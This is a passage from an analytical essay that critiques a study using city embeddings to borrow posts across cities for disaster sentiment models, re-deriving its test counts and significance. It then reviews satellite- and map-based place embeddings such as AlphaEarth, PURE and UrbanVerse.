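| Donor A | 20 | 0.62 | 12.4 | 9% | 6% |
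| Donor B | 300 | 0.38 | 113.3 | 83% | 3% |

The large city again has most of the weight. If all the posts counted equally, the target would have 3% of the weight, so the similarity weights raise its share by only 4 percentage points. Suppose every post contains "still here", and 80% of posts are negative in the target and in A, but 20% are negative in B. The weighted posts would pull the model's estimate of the negative share in the target towards 30%.

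Raising γ shifts weight from B to A, but the target never has a majority. At a γ of about 27, A and B have equal totals and the target has 21%. Even if all the donor weight went to A, the target would have only a third of the total.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a donor's total contribution depends on both its similarity and the number of posts used. One possible remedy is to divide each α_ij by the donor's number of posts, though this is an illustration and not part of their method. The donors together would then weigh as much as one local post, and the target would keep 10/11 of the total. In the "still here" example, the estimate would be about 78%.

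That may borrow too little. A developer could give the donors the combined weight of M local posts, so a target with n posts would keep a share n / (n + M) of the total weight. The error formula for borrowing gives M = s²/b², which is about 11 if the label variance s² is 0.25 and the donors are off by b = 15 points. It gives M = 1 only if the donors are 50 points off. The formula applies to averages, so it is only a rough guide for training a classifier.

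Another weakness of the weights is that they always add up to 1 across the donors and depend only on the differences between similarities. Donors with similarities of 0.2 and 0.1 get the same weights, 0.62 and 0.38, as donors with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8. A city with no close match therefore borrows as heavily as a city with very close matches. If such a city has only one eligible donor, that donor's posts count as much as the city's own.

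The published label percentages give an idea of how much real cities borrowed. In Tulare, 27.27% of labelled posts were positive and 54.55% negative before borrowing, compared with 20.78% and 25.97% afterwards. The smallest post counts that fit these percentages are 11 before and 77 after, so 66 of the 77 posts (86%) would have come from elsewhere. The same method gives an increase from 12 posts to 116 for Riverside and from 29 to 105 for San Diego.

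These figures are unweighted post counts. If Tulare's 66 extra posts came from a single donor, Tulare's own posts would have 14% of the total weight. If they came from five equally similar donors, each borrowed post would have a weight of 0.2, and Tulare's share would be 45%. The unreported value of K therefore greatly affects how local the "city-specific" model is.

### Where the method comes from

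The loss originated in recommender systems. *BPR* (2012), which Rendle and colleagues first presented in 2009, trains on pairs of items and aims to score an item a user chose above one the user did not. In *Multiple Pairwise Ranking with Implicit Feedback* (2018), Yu, Zhang and colleagues objected that users may ignore an item because they have never seen it. They separated items that users had probably rejected from items they had probably not seen, and combined two inequalities into one sum weighted by λ, which is 0.7 by default.

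At λ = 0.5, the middle term cancels out there too, but that matters less in a shop, where nobody knows whether a customer would like a product they haven't seen. The risk scores of the middle cities are known, so there is less reason to leave their position undetermined.

Runlong Yu, the first author of the 2018 paper, also worked on the city method and on the lake study it draws on. In the lake study, *Learning to Retrieve for Environmental Knowledge Discovery*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) predict water temperature and dissolved oxygen in 356 lakes in the US Midwest. Their encoder produces an embedding of one month of conditions in one lake. A positive example might be the same lake in the same month of another year, or another lake at the same time. The method finds the months most similar to the target month and fine-tunes a model for the target on their measurements.

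The lake method has four safeguards that the city method lacks. One is that it averages the errors within each borrowed month before applying the similarity weight, so a month with 30 measurements does not outweigh one with three. Another is that it includes the target when scaling the weights to add up to 1. In the example with donors A and B, this rule would give the target 37% of the weight, A 33% and B 30%. If the donors' similarities were only 0.2 and 0.1, the target's share would rise to 77%.

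The lake encoder also trains together with the prediction model, so prediction errors help shape which months count as similar. The city encoder trains separately and gets no feedback on whether borrowing from a particular city improves sentiment predictions.

The lake method does not always borrow. Luo and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with one trained on whole years without borrowing, then train a classifier to predict which will do better for a given month. They warn that indiscriminate borrowing can add noise and worsen predictions where conditions are stable. The city method adapts the model for every target. A similar check would be hard to add because a dozen labelled posts from a town are too few to show which model works better.

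With these safeguards, the lake method had the lowest average error on all six of its prediction tasks. Its error for summer temperatures in deep water was 11.6% lower than that of a standard neural network of the same size. This is evidence for borrowing between lakes, which all follow the same physical laws, but no comparable law governs how residents of different cities write about a fire.

Ma and colleagues also cite research on streams as a precedent for transferring knowledge from data-rich to data-poor places. In *GREAT*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) predict stream temperatures in watersheds that supplied no training data. They train a model on altered versions of the data from one well-monitored watershed and use sparsely monitored watersheds to check which alterations help it work elsewhere. The method has no place embeddings and does not choose source watersheds by similarity,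 so it supports the general idea of transfer but not the use of city embeddings to choose which cities' posts to borrow.

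## Did city embeddings reduce the bias in two disaster studies?

Adapting the sentiment model to each city raised its average score slightly in both disasters. Ma and colleagues report scores only for all test posts together, so the published results do not show whether predictions improved in cities with few posts. Checking this would require scores for each city, or at least separate scores for urban and non-urban cities.

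The California posts date from January 2025, when the wildfires forced more than 200,000 people to evacuate and destroyed over 18,000 structures. After cleaning, 28,267 posts remained, from 13 urban and 16 non-urban cities. The Florida posts run from 20 September to 5 October 2024, a period that includes Hurricane Helene's landfall on 26 September. After cleaning, 40,880 posts remained, from 14 urban and 15 non-urban cities.

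### The published scores

Ma and colleagues compared seven models. VADER scores a post by looking up its words in a list. RoBERTa is a text encoder from 2019, and Mistral is the small language model that also supplied the machine-made training labels. The other four are versions of the team's own model, with or without movement figures and with or without adaptation to each city. The last row of the table, a calculation added for comparison, gives the scores of a rule that labels every post neutral.

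| Model | California macro-F1 | Florida macro-F1 | California accuracy | Florida accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.2010 | 0.5238 | 0.1954 | 0.5300 |
| RoBERTa | 0.4444 | 0.7234 | 0.6051 | 0.7500 |
| Mistral | 0.5107 | 0.7363 | 0.6792 | 0.7500 |
| Text only, shared | 0.2778 | 0.7298 | 0.7143 | 0.7540 |
| Text only, adapted to each city | 0.3967 | 0.7266 | 0.7237 | 0.7480 |
| Text and movement, shared | 0.5549 | 0.7483 | 0.7547 | 0.7680 |
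| Text and movement, adapted to each city | 0.5923 | 0.7615 | 0.7722 | 0.7780 |
| Every post neutral (calculated) | 0.2778 | 0.2050 | 0.7143 | 0.4440 |

With movement figures, adaptation raised macro-F1 by 0.037 in California and 0.013 in Florida. With text alone, it raised the score by 0.119 in California and lowered it by 0.003 in Florida.

Ma and colleagues also tried writing the movement figures into the text as words. With this model, adaptation raised macro-F1 from 0.3281 to 0.4184 in California but lowered it from 0.7006 to 0.6885 in Florida. Adaptation therefore made two of the three kinds of model slightly worse in Florida. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that cross-city learning does not consistently improve the text-only model, and conclude that its benefit depends on what it is combined with.

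### A baseline that probably calls every post neutral

The shared text-only model's California scores match those of the all-neutral rule to four decimal places. If 5/7 of the test posts are neutral, a model that labels everything neutral has an accuracy of 5/7, or 0.7143. Its recall is 1 for neutral posts and 0 for the other two classes, which averages 0.3333, the figure in the study's February version. Its F1 for neutral posts is

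2 × (5/7) × 1 / (5/7 + 1) = 0.8333,

and dividing by three gives a macro-F1 of 0.2778. The paper does not mention this, but it is hard to see how else all three scores could match.

The gains from adaptation (0.2778 to 0.3967) and from adding movement figures (0.2778 to 0.5549) are therefore both weak comparisons, because they are measured against a model that had apparently learned nothing from the posts. RoBERTa, which also uses only text, scores 0.4444, so California's posts do contain usable evidence of sentiment. In Florida, where the text-only model works, movement figures add just 0.0185.

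The most likely cause is the mix of labels. In California, 71% of the test posts are neutral, so a classifier attached to a frozen text encoder can do fairly well by labeling every post neutral. Florida's posts are much more evenly divided among the labels.

### A gain of 13 posts and a gain of 5

Judging by the published accuracies, the test sets probably contained 742 posts for California and 500 for Florida. All nine accuracies for each state, including California's two for movement written as text, correspond to whole numbers of correct posts out of those totals. With test sets of those sizes, adaptation would have raised the number of correct labels from 560 to 573 in California and from 384 to 389 in Florida.

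The post counts in the next table are inferred using the F1 scores for each class. They reproduce the published accuracy, recall and F1 of both models in both states. "Before" is the shared model with movement figures, and "after" is the adapted model.

| Posts, by human label | Number | Correct before | Correct after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, negative | 144 | 57 | 48 | 0.4790 | 0.4404 |
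| California, neutral | 530 | 485 | 496 | 0.8524 | 0.8687 |
| California, positive | 68 | 18 | 29 | 0.3333 | 0.4677 |
| Florida, negative | 202 | 165 | 164 | 0.7820 | 0.7885 |
| Florida, neutral | 222 | 172 | 174 | 0.7818 | 0.7927 |
| Florida, positive | 76 | 47 | 51 | 0.6812 | 0.7034 |

In California, the adapted model correctly identified 11 more positive posts and 11 more neutral ones, but 9 fewer negative ones. It missed two-thirds of the negative posts, which cover fear, loss and danger. Its macro-F1 rose only because its F1 for positive posts rose, and these make up 9% of the test set. If F1 for positive posts had stayed at 0.3333, macro-F1 would have fallen to 0.5475.

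Mistral had the best F1 for negative posts in California, at 0.5383. (Its class scores do not fit the same 742 posts, so that comparison may not be exact.)

A higher macro-F1 also does not guarantee a more accurate map. The human labels give the 742 Californian posts a map score of (68 − 144) / (68 + 144) = −0.36. The F1 scores imply that the shared model labelled 40 posts positive and 94 negative, giving a score of −0.40, while the adapted model labelled 56 positive and 74 negative, giving −0.14. Adaptation therefore moved the score from 0.04 below the correct value to 0.22 above it, because the shared model's mistakes, though more numerous, had largely cancelled out.

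In Florida the score improved. The human labels give −0.45, the shared model −0.56 and the adapted model −0.51.

### Could the gain be chance?

Both models labelled the same posts, so a fair comparison uses McNemar's test, which counts only the posts that one model got right and the other got wrong. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this test to public rankings of language models. In 11 of 40 comparisons on one leaderboard, the gap between models was too small for a benchmark of that size to detect reliably. One of these gaps, 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions, fell just short of significance on the exact version of the test.

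If adaptation made no real difference, each post on which the models differ in this way would be equally likely to favour either model. Florida's class counts imply at least seven such posts, with six favouring the adapted model and one the shared model. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 12.5% of the time. If the models differed on more posts, a net gain of five would be even weaker evidence.

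California's counts imply that the two models differ on at least 31 of the 742 posts. At that minimum, 22 posts favour the adapted model and nine favour the shared one. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 3%. The probability for the same net gain of 13 posts stays below the usual 5% threshold only if the models differ on no more than 37 posts, and the actual number is not published.

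Kotawala also gives a formula for the number of test items needed to detect a gap of a given size four times out of five. The formula gives a minimum of 1,060 posts in California and 1,090 in Florida for gains as large as these, assuming the smallest possible number of disagreements.

The improvement on California's positive posts is better supported. A rise from 18 to 29 correct out of 68 would be statistically significant if the models differed on no more than 25 of those posts. The rise may reflect a real change in the model, but that alone does not show that the cities' own sentiment caused it.

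These calculations treat posts as independent, which probably understates the uncertainty. Posts from one city on one day share the same movement figures, so the model may get many of them wrong together. When Kotawala accounted for correlation between questions on the same subject, unresolved gaps between neighbouring models on a second leaderboard rose from four to six out of nine. Results can also vary by chance between training runs, and neither version of the study reports confidence intervals or repeated runs.

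### Why more balanced labels are not evidence of less bias

As evidence of better representation, Ma and colleagues compare the shares of posts labeled positive and negative in each city's training data before and after adding posts from donor cities.

| City | Positive before | Positive after | Negative before | Negative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, California | 25% | 28.45% | 41.67% | 31.9% |
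| San Diego, California | 34.48% | 35.24% | 44.83% | 40.95% |
| Tulare, California | 27.27% | 20.78% | 54.55% | 25.97% |
| Merced, California | 0% | 34% | 50% | 39% |
| Tampa, Florida | 13.78% | 13.15% | 48.08% | 47.32% |
| Jacksonville, Florida | 8.85% | 11.36% | 35.63% | 44.97% |
| Palm Coast, Florida | 5.00% | 11.16% | 60.00% | 53.65% |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 8.42% | 10.41% | 47.37% | 54.69% |

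The paper describes the urban cities as relatively stable and the non-urban ones as changing more, and concludes that augmentation adds representation for cities that are less visible online. But Jacksonville, one of the stable examples, had a larger change in its negative share (9.3 points) than Palm Coast (6.4) or Daytona Beach (7.3).

More importantly, the shares would change most in cities with few posts whatever posts were added. If a city has n posts of its own with a negative share p, and borrows m posts with a negative share d, the new share is

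(np + md) / (n + m).

The gap between the city's figure and its donors' average shrinks to n / (n + m) of its former size. The formula does not use the true share, so the city's figure moves towards the donors' average even if that average is wrong for the city.

Six of Tulare's estimated 11 local posts would be negative, or 55%. The 66 posts borrowed from its donors make up about 86% of its total, and 14 of them, or 21%, would be negative. Adding the borrowed posts would reduce the gap between Tulare's share of negative posts and its donors' share from 33 percentage points to less than 5.

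Augmentation lowered the estimated share of negative posts in Tulare from 54% to 26%, but we can't tell from these figures alone whether the estimate became more accurate. If a full reading of the posts would find 55% negative, augmentation turned an almost perfect estimate into one that is 29 points too low. If a full reading would find 21%, augmentation cut the error from 33 points to 5.

Tulare's own posts are weak evidence that it differs from its donors. If its true negative share were 21%, a sample of 11 posts would contain six or more negative ones less than 2% of the time. But Tulare was picked as an example from 29 cities because its figures changed so much, so an unusual sample is not very surprising.

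Merced's original figures are consistent with only two posts, one negative and one neutral. Its positive share then rose from 0% to 34%, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends heavily on posts from other cities rather than more posts from Merced.

Making the data more balanced could make it worse for Chico. The city had no negative posts before augmentation, and the paper treats this as a gap to fill. But Chico is more than 400 miles north of Los Angeles, so its residents may have written few fearful or angry posts about the January fires. The city embeddings reflect long-term wildfire risk, not which places were burning that month. If Chico's donors included cities near the fires, their posts would add fear that people in Chico had not expressed.

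The February version suggests that the new negative posts reflect the cities' closeness to the fires and the resulting emotional impact. But people in other cities wrote these posts, so the posts cannot support that explanation.

Borrowing may also explain why the adapted model overestimates positive sentiment in California. In the four Californian examples, augmentation raised the ratio of positive to negative posts to between 0.8 and 0.9. That ratio is 0.47 in the test set, 0.43 in the shared model's predictions, and 0.76 in the adapted model's. Four cities are too few to confirm this explanation, but researchers could check it by comparing the label mix across all 29.

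### Do the maps show real local differences?

The adapted model's map of California has sharper contrasts than the others. It scores Pasadena at +0.25, compared with −0.47 from a text-only model and −0.61 from Mistral. It scores neighbouring Altadena at −0.40, compared with −0.65 from both of the others. It scores Los Angeles at −1, compared with −0.5 from the text-only model and −0.33 from Mistral.

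In Florida, the standard deviation of scores between cities, weighted by sample size, was 7.22 percentage points for the adapted model, 6.66 for the text-only model and 6.11 for Mistral.

Ma and colleagues present these differences as greater sensitivity to local conditions. They may be right, but 29 separately adapted models also make 29 different sets of errors, which would increase the contrasts too. Comparing each city's score with human labels from that city would test their interpretation, but neither version includes that comparison.

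The Los Angeles score of −1 looks like an error, because a city scores exactly −1 only if it has no positive posts. In the Californian test set, about a third of the posts with any sentiment were positive. If posts from Los Angeles had the same mix, the chance of 20 of them all being negative would be less than 1 in 2,000, and the state's largest city presumably supplied far more than 20.

The contrast between Pasadena and Altadena seems more plausible, since the Eaton fire devastated Altadena. The paper calls it consistent with reported differences in the timing of evacuations. But the February version describes those differences as being within Altadena, where areas west of Lake Avenue reportedly received evacuation orders hours after areas to the east. A single score for Altadena cannot show that delay, and the delay doesn't explain why Pasadena should score above zero.

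The paper also presents two opposite changes as progress. Augmentation makes the label shares in the training data more balanced across cities, while the maps of predictions show greater differences between cities. Either change could be an improvement, but neither is evidence of one without a trusted figure for each city.

### The link with movement

The study also examines how closely predicted sentiment tracks local travel, using R², the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other explains. In Altadena, R² was 0.606 for the adapted model and 0.551 for a text-only one. The corresponding values were 0.194 and 0.118 in Los Angeles, and 0.024 and 0.003 in Daytona Beach. More positive sentiment was associated with more travel in the four Californian cities examined, and with less travel in Tampa, Jacksonville and Ocala.

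The adapted model has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it receives the movement figures as an input. It can label more posts negative on days when few people travel, whatever the posts contain, which makes its predictions follow movement more closely. Ma and colleagues accept that the result is not independent validation. They add that movement may reflect routine travel or economic activity as well as the disaster.

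Shared timing could also produce a correlation. If a fire interrupts travel and frightens people in the same week, both series will fall and recover together, even if the model learns nothing about individual posts. Comparing movement with human-labelled posts would at least remove the circularity.

The text-only figures are also puzzling, because the paper attributes them to the shared text-only model, whose California test scores match those from labelling every post neutral. If the model did label every post neutral, every day would have the same average sentiment, and there would be nothing to correlate with movement. The researchers may have averaged probabilities instead of labels, or used a different model from the one in the table of scores.

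The two versions also name different suppliers of phone movement data, but every California score they share is identical to four decimal places, even for models that use this data. Data from a different supplier would almost certainly have changed at least one prediction.

The average wildfire risk score across Californian census tracts also changed, from 2.23 in the February version's summary to 1.08 in the October version's. The October version also restricts donors to cities with labelled posts. Either change could alter which cities supply posts to which others, but the adapted model's scores are the same in both versions. The simplest explanation is that the researchers ran the California experiments once and later revised the description, in which case at least one version gives an incorrect account of how they obtained the results.

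### The comparisons that are missing

The study includes several ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see what it contributes. Freezing both encoders gave better scores than retraining them, and supplying movement as numbers worked better than describing it in words. These results are useful for building a sentiment model, but they provide little evidence on whether the city embeddings are a good way to choose donors.

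In one ablation, Ma and colleagues trained the city encoder on all 938 Californian cities, then on only the 29 with posts, and compared the resulting embeddings using tables of the similarities between cities. The larger set gave smoother patterns and clearer clusters, and they report a similar result for Florida's 956 cities. Smoother patterns don't necessarily make the embeddings more useful, however, and the researchers do not report testing this by adapting the sentiment model with each set of embeddings and comparing the predictions.

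Even if the gain from adaptation is real, its cause is unclear. Compared with the shared model, the adapted model gets extra training, has separate adjustable parameters for each city, gives more weight to the city's own posts, and uses borrowed posts. Only the choice of borrowed posts depends on the city embeddings. The comparisons in this table would separate these explanations, but neither version includes any of them.

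| Alternative to the full method | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Adapt each city's model using only its own posts | Does borrowing help at all? |
| Borrow the same number of posts from randomly chosen cities | Does it matter which cities are the donors? |
| Borrow from cities with the closest risk scores or census figures | Do learned embeddings choose better than the raw data? |
| Borrow from the nearest cities on the map | Is similarity more useful than distance? |
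| Keep one shared model but give positive posts more weight in training | Would a simple correction for a rare class bring the same gain? |

The comparison with matching on raw risk scores matters most for the claim about embeddings, because training rewards the encoder for ordering cities by risk. If picking the cities with the nearest scores worked as well, the encoder would be unnecessary. The comparison with giving positive posts extra weight matters because all of California's gain in macro-F1 comes from the positive class.

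A fairness claim also needs the results broken down by place. Without that breakdown, all 13 additional correct labels could be for posts from Los Angeles, or non-urban cities could have gained 20 and urban ones lost seven. Scores for single cities would be very noisy, because California's 742 test posts average 26 per city and Florida's 500 average 17. A combined score for the 16 non-urban Californian cities would be more informative.

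### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers can test a method for data-poor places on a data-rich place by setting most of its data aside, applying the method to what is left, and comparing the result with the full data. Survey researchers have done this for years.

Srebotnjak, Mokdad and Murray (2010), in *A novel framework for validating and applying standardized small area measurement strategies*, applied this method to estimates of diabetes in US counties. They took counties with more than 900 survey respondents over nine years (121 for men and 196 for women) and treated the full results as the truth. They then drew random samples equivalent to 100, 50 or 10 respondents a year and refitted their models, repeating this ten times for each sample size.

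With 10 respondents a year, models that used county characteristics such as income and education agreed well with the full data, at about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell as low as 0.16 for models without these characteristics, even though some of those models used data from neighbouring counties instead. Srebotnjak and colleagues estimate that adding good local characteristics can help as much as increasing the sample size five- to tenfold.

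This is encouraging for the idea behind city embeddings, which also rely on census data. But diabetes closely follows age, race and education, while feelings about a particular fire may depend more on where it burned. Ten respondents a year also add up to 90 over nine years, about eight times Tulare's 11 posts.

In *The Distribution of Climate Change Public Opinion in Canada*, Mildenberger, Howe and colleagues (2016) tested opinion estimates from smaller samples. They reduced Ontario's 1,642 respondents to as few as 21 and repeated this 99 times. They also cut five electoral districts to between 25 and 5 respondents each. Multilevel regression and post-stratification beat the raw averages on all five questions in the districts, but the two methods did about equally well in the provinces. The benchmark figures for the districts were themselves noisy, because the full samples had only 29 to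 68 respondents.

Researchers can also use the test to choose between methods, as *Cigarette smoking prevalence in US counties* did to choose a model of local smoking rates.

Annotators could label about 600 disaster posts from a city that has many, such as Tampa. The researchers would set aside 500, enough to measure the city's share of negative posts with a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points, and draw 11 training posts from the rest. They would also have to remove the city's other posts from every earlier stage, including training on machine-made labels, so that the shared model doesn't learn from data the city is supposed to lack.

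They would then run the full method and each alternative, and compare the predictions with the 500 labels. The comparison should include recall for each class and the error in the city's map score as well as overall accuracy, because accuracy can rise while the model misses more negative posts, as it did in the Californian results.

The researchers would need to repeat the test with many different draws of 11 posts, since a single draw might give a good result by chance. They would also need many cities, because a hundred draws from Tampa would show only whether Tampa's donors suit Tampa. The most informative cities would be those whose residents reacted differently from people in places with similar risk scores, because borrowing is most likely to make results worse there.

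It would be good evidence for the method if donors chosen by embeddings brought the estimates closer to the full data than local posts alone, random donors, or donors with similar risk scores did. If random donors did just as well, the benefit would come from having more training data rather than from the embeddings.

Small towns may be harder to match than a large city with most of its posts removed, so annotators should also label more posts from small places. The 29 Californian cities average 975 collected posts each, so at least some of the non-urban ones probably have enough unlabelled posts. Labelling 100 more posts from each of the 16 non-urban cities would take 1,600 labels, fewer than the 2,000 that annotators have already produced for each disaster. It would also exceed the minimum of 1,060 test posts needed to detect a gain as large as California's.

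Removing posts at random imitates Ashby's shortage of posts but not Colby's missing residents. To imitate Colby, researchers could remove most posts from neighbourhoods under evacuation orders, then check whether adaptation restores the city's original score. Borrowed posts could help only if evacuated residents in the donor cities had kept posting and the method gave their posts enough weight to replace the missing ones.

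## Do embeddings built from satellite images, maps and movement data avoid the problem?

They avoid part of the problem, because satellites photograph a town whether or not its residents post. A model can therefore compute an embedding for places that are missing from every social-media dataset. But that embedding describes buildings, roads and vegetation, not what residents think or feel. To turn it into an estimate, researchers also need known values of whatever they are estimating. The maps, street photos, phone records and reviews they add to satellite images are uneven too.

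Embeddings built from satellite images are appealing partly because they can cover places evenly. AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model, condenses satellite observations into 64 numbers per year for each 10-metre square of land, so a village in Ethiopia gets as many numbers per square as Manhattan. Researchers can use these numbers without running the model because Google publishes them.

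### From a place to an estimate

One way to train a place embedding is to hide some of the data and have the model fill it in. *UrbanVerse* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides cities into hexagons with 150-metre sides. In each hexagon, it counts the points of interest (shops, schools, restaurants and other mapped places) in 15 categories, using OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. It takes short random walks from each hexagon through its neighbours, hides the counts for 30% of the hexagons along the way, and trains a model to reconstruct them. To do this well, the model has to learn which kinds of places tend to occur near each other. A district's embedding combines the embeddings of the hexagons that overlap it, weighted by the amount of overlap.

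Another way is to match two descriptions of the same place. A block of flats and a block of offices can look alike from above, so Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Urban functional knowledge transfer through global representations amid uneven data*, add information about how people use buildings. They turned 84.6 million points of interest into short sentences giving each one's category and name, and used a language model to turn each sentence into an embedding. They then trained an encoder to convert the AlphaEarth numbers for a 100-metre square into a new embedding, z, that lies close to the embedding t of a sentence about the same square. The main penalty for square i is

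−log [exp(z_i · t_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · t_j / τ)],

where the sum runs over all the sentences in the training batch and τ is 0.07. Suppose a batch has two sentences. If the square's similarity is 0.9 to its own sentence and 0.7 to the other, the penalty is 0.06. If both similarities are 0.8, the penalty is 0.69. A matching penalty works in the opposite direction, from sentences to squares, and other terms keep the new embeddings close to AlphaEarth's original pattern of similarities.

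After training, Liu and colleagues discard the sentences. The encoder, which they call PURE, then needs only a square's AlphaEarth numbers and its coordinates, so it can produce embeddings for places with no points of interest on the map.

An embedding is not yet an estimate of anything. For each country and each outcome, such as population, Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network on squares where the value was known, then tested it on squares they had kept out. They report

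R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than predicting the average for every square, and a negative value means they are worse than that. Across 142 countries and territories and five outcomes, the average R² was 0.792 with AlphaEarth and 0.830 with PURE.

These scores are weaker evidence about people than they seem. Three of the five outcomes (night-time light, surface temperature and fine-particle pollution) come largely from satellite measurements, so the test partly uses satellite data to predict satellite data. The other two, population and economic output, are gridded estimates rather than direct counts. In a country with a poor census, an embedding could score well by reproducing another model's mistakes.

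### A test on Staten Island

Sun and colleagues trained their embedding model, UrbanVerse, on Chicago and San Francisco, then applied it to Manhattan and to Staten Island, a mostly suburban borough of New York with about half a million residents. They describe Staten Island as relatively underdeveloped and short of data. Two of their six outcomes, crime and calls to city services, were unavailable there. The table compares UrbanVerse with FlexiReg, which performed best on Staten Island among seven earlier methods. The fifth column, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the variation left unexplained by FlexiReg was explained by UrbanVerse.

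| Outcome | FlexiReg R², Staten Island | UrbanVerse R², Staten Island | Published gain | Cut in unexplained variation | UrbanVerse R², Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.389 | 0.603 | 55.0% | 35% | 0.626 |
| Check-ins | 0.407 | 0.533 | 31.0% | 21% | 0.781 |
| Carbon emissions | 0.609 | 0.781 | 28.2% | 44% | 0.389 |
| Night-time light | 0.869 | 0.945 | 8.7% | 58% | 0.492 |

UrbanVerse still leaves about 40% of the variation in population unexplained, although its 55% gain there sounds the most impressive. Percentage gains in R² are largest where the starting score is low. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues report a gain of 1,433% for a model whose R² rose from −0.012 to 0.160. Night-time light has the smallest percentage gain in the table, but UrbanVerse removed more than half of the remaining error.

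Population was about as predictable on Staten Island as in Manhattan. Check-ins, the outcome most like social-media activity, were much less predictable on Staten Island, with an R² of 0.533 compared with 0.781 in Manhattan. These comparisons are rough, because R² depends on how much an outcome varies within each place as well as on the size of the errors.

The test shows that an embedding model trained on other cities can produce useful embeddings for a new place, but the model still needs data about that place. UrbanVerse takes Staten Island's own points of interest as input, so a town that volunteers have not mapped would appear in the input as a town without shops or schools. Its predictor is trained separately, on districts where the outcomes are known. Staten Island is also part of one of the best-documented cities in the world, so the result is weak evidence about remote towns.

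### Transfer works best between similar places

PURE is less exposed to gaps in map data because it uses points of interest only in training. Those gaps are large. In Liu and colleagues' data, North America has 37.5 points of interest per 1,000 people, about 31 times Africa's 1.2.

Countries with few points of interest still benefited from PURE. Ethiopia has 0.09 points of interest per 1,000 people, and PURE raised its average R² by 0.022. Uzbekistan, with 0.41, gained 0.117, more than the United Kingdom, which has 36.5 and gained 0.034. Across countries, the density of points of interest had no significant relation to the gain for population, economic output or night-time light, and only a weak one for temperature and pollution.

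Liu and colleagues then withheld data in 15 large cities on six continents. With AlphaEarth alone, the average R² was 0.777. Training PURE on all the points of interest in a city's country raised it by 0.043. When they removed the city's own points of interest and retrained the encoder, the gain was still 0.038, or 88% of the original. Even 1% of the points of interest from the rest of the country raised the average R² to 0.790.

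In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a separate encoder on each of the 15 countries and tested each one in all 15 cities. The encoders were less reliable in cities outside the country they were trained on.

| Source of the points of interest | Combinations tested | Combinations that beat AlphaEarth alone |
|---|---|---|
| The city's own country | 15 | 15 (100%) |
| Another country on the same continent | 28 | 26 (93%) |
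| A country on another continent | 182 | 62 (34%) |

Over all 210 combinations of a city and an encoder trained on a foreign country, the average change in R² was −0.001, so most transfers between continents were useless or harmful (negative transfer). However, an encoder trained on the United States raised the average R² in Montreal by 0.068, and one trained on Thailand raised it in Mumbai by 0.054.

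As Liu and colleagues point out, all of these tests used known values from the target city to train the final predictor. The tests left out the city's points of interest but not its population or economic figures. The results therefore suggest that embeddings can work without a detailed local map, but they don't show whether local measurements of the outcome are also unnecessary. For disaster sentiment, those measurements would be labelled posts, which a data-poor town lacks.

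### Some outcomes and cities are much harder than others

Results for one city or outcome may not hold for another. *CityRep* (2026) tests 11 kinds of embedding on eight tasks in London, New York, Singapore, Sydney, Mumbai, Nairobi, Jakarta and Cape Town. It divides each city into a 10-by-10 grid of blocks and keeps whole blocks out of training. Many earlier studies chose test locations at random, so most were next to a training location and a model could score well by copying values from neighbouring locations. *CityRep* finds that choosing test locations at random inflates most scores and changes which models rank highest. Scores are inflated most for finely mapped outcomes such as population.

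The table gives the average R² over the eight cities for five of the models.

| Model | Input | Economic output | Night-time light | Fine-particle pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AETHER | Satellite data and points of interest | 0.750 | 0.537 | 0.568 |
| AlphaEarth | Satellite data | 0.612 | 0.650 | 0.390 |
| TESSERA | Satellite data | 0.581 | 0.595 | 0.396 |
| Place2Vec | Points of interest | 0.191 | 0.303 | 0.063 |
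| Position encoding | Coordinates only | 0.132 | 0.237 | 0.492 |

The three satellite-based models ranked highest overall, but a model given only coordinates predicted pollution better than AlphaEarth did, probably because pollution changes gradually across a city. No city was easy or hard for every task, and the best model varied by city. AETHER, from the same London laboratory as the benchmark, is an earlier attempt to combine AlphaEarth with points of interest.

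*CityRep* covers eight major cities and does not test how scores change when a city's map or image data are thin. Uneven data also affected the benchmark itself. It uses points of interest in place of one model's original movement data because no consistent movement data existed for all eight cities. The results for residents' ages cover only the four cities with the most reliable figures.

Differences between US cities are also large. *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (Gong, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used the satellite models AlphaEarth, Prithvi and Clay to predict 14 neighbourhood indicators in six metropolitan areas from 2020 to 2023. The paper reports R² values for all six areas together.

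| Indicator | AlphaEarth | Prithvi | Clay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers who drive alone | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Share who use public transport | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Violent crime | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Median household income | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Petty crime | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Share who cycle | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Predictions were best for outcomes that depend on things visible from above, such as how densely people live. Cycling depends more on safe junctions and local policy, which satellite images show poorly. Health was also fairly predictable, with an R² of 0.69 for obesity using AlphaEarth. But the health figures for each census tract are small-area estimates, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention produces with multilevel regression and post-stratification, so the embeddings may be predicting the demographic pattern built into that model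 as much as residents' actual health.

Gong and colleagues also tested each metropolitan area separately. AlphaEarth's average R² for travel was about 0.53 in Seattle and 0.15 in Houston. For crime, it was about 0.62 in Atlanta and 0.37 in Houston, where Clay reached 0.55. The Houston predictor was trained on Houston's own neighbourhoods, so its low travel score is not a failure to transfer between cities. One possible reason is that commuting habits vary less there, which leaves less for a model to explain.

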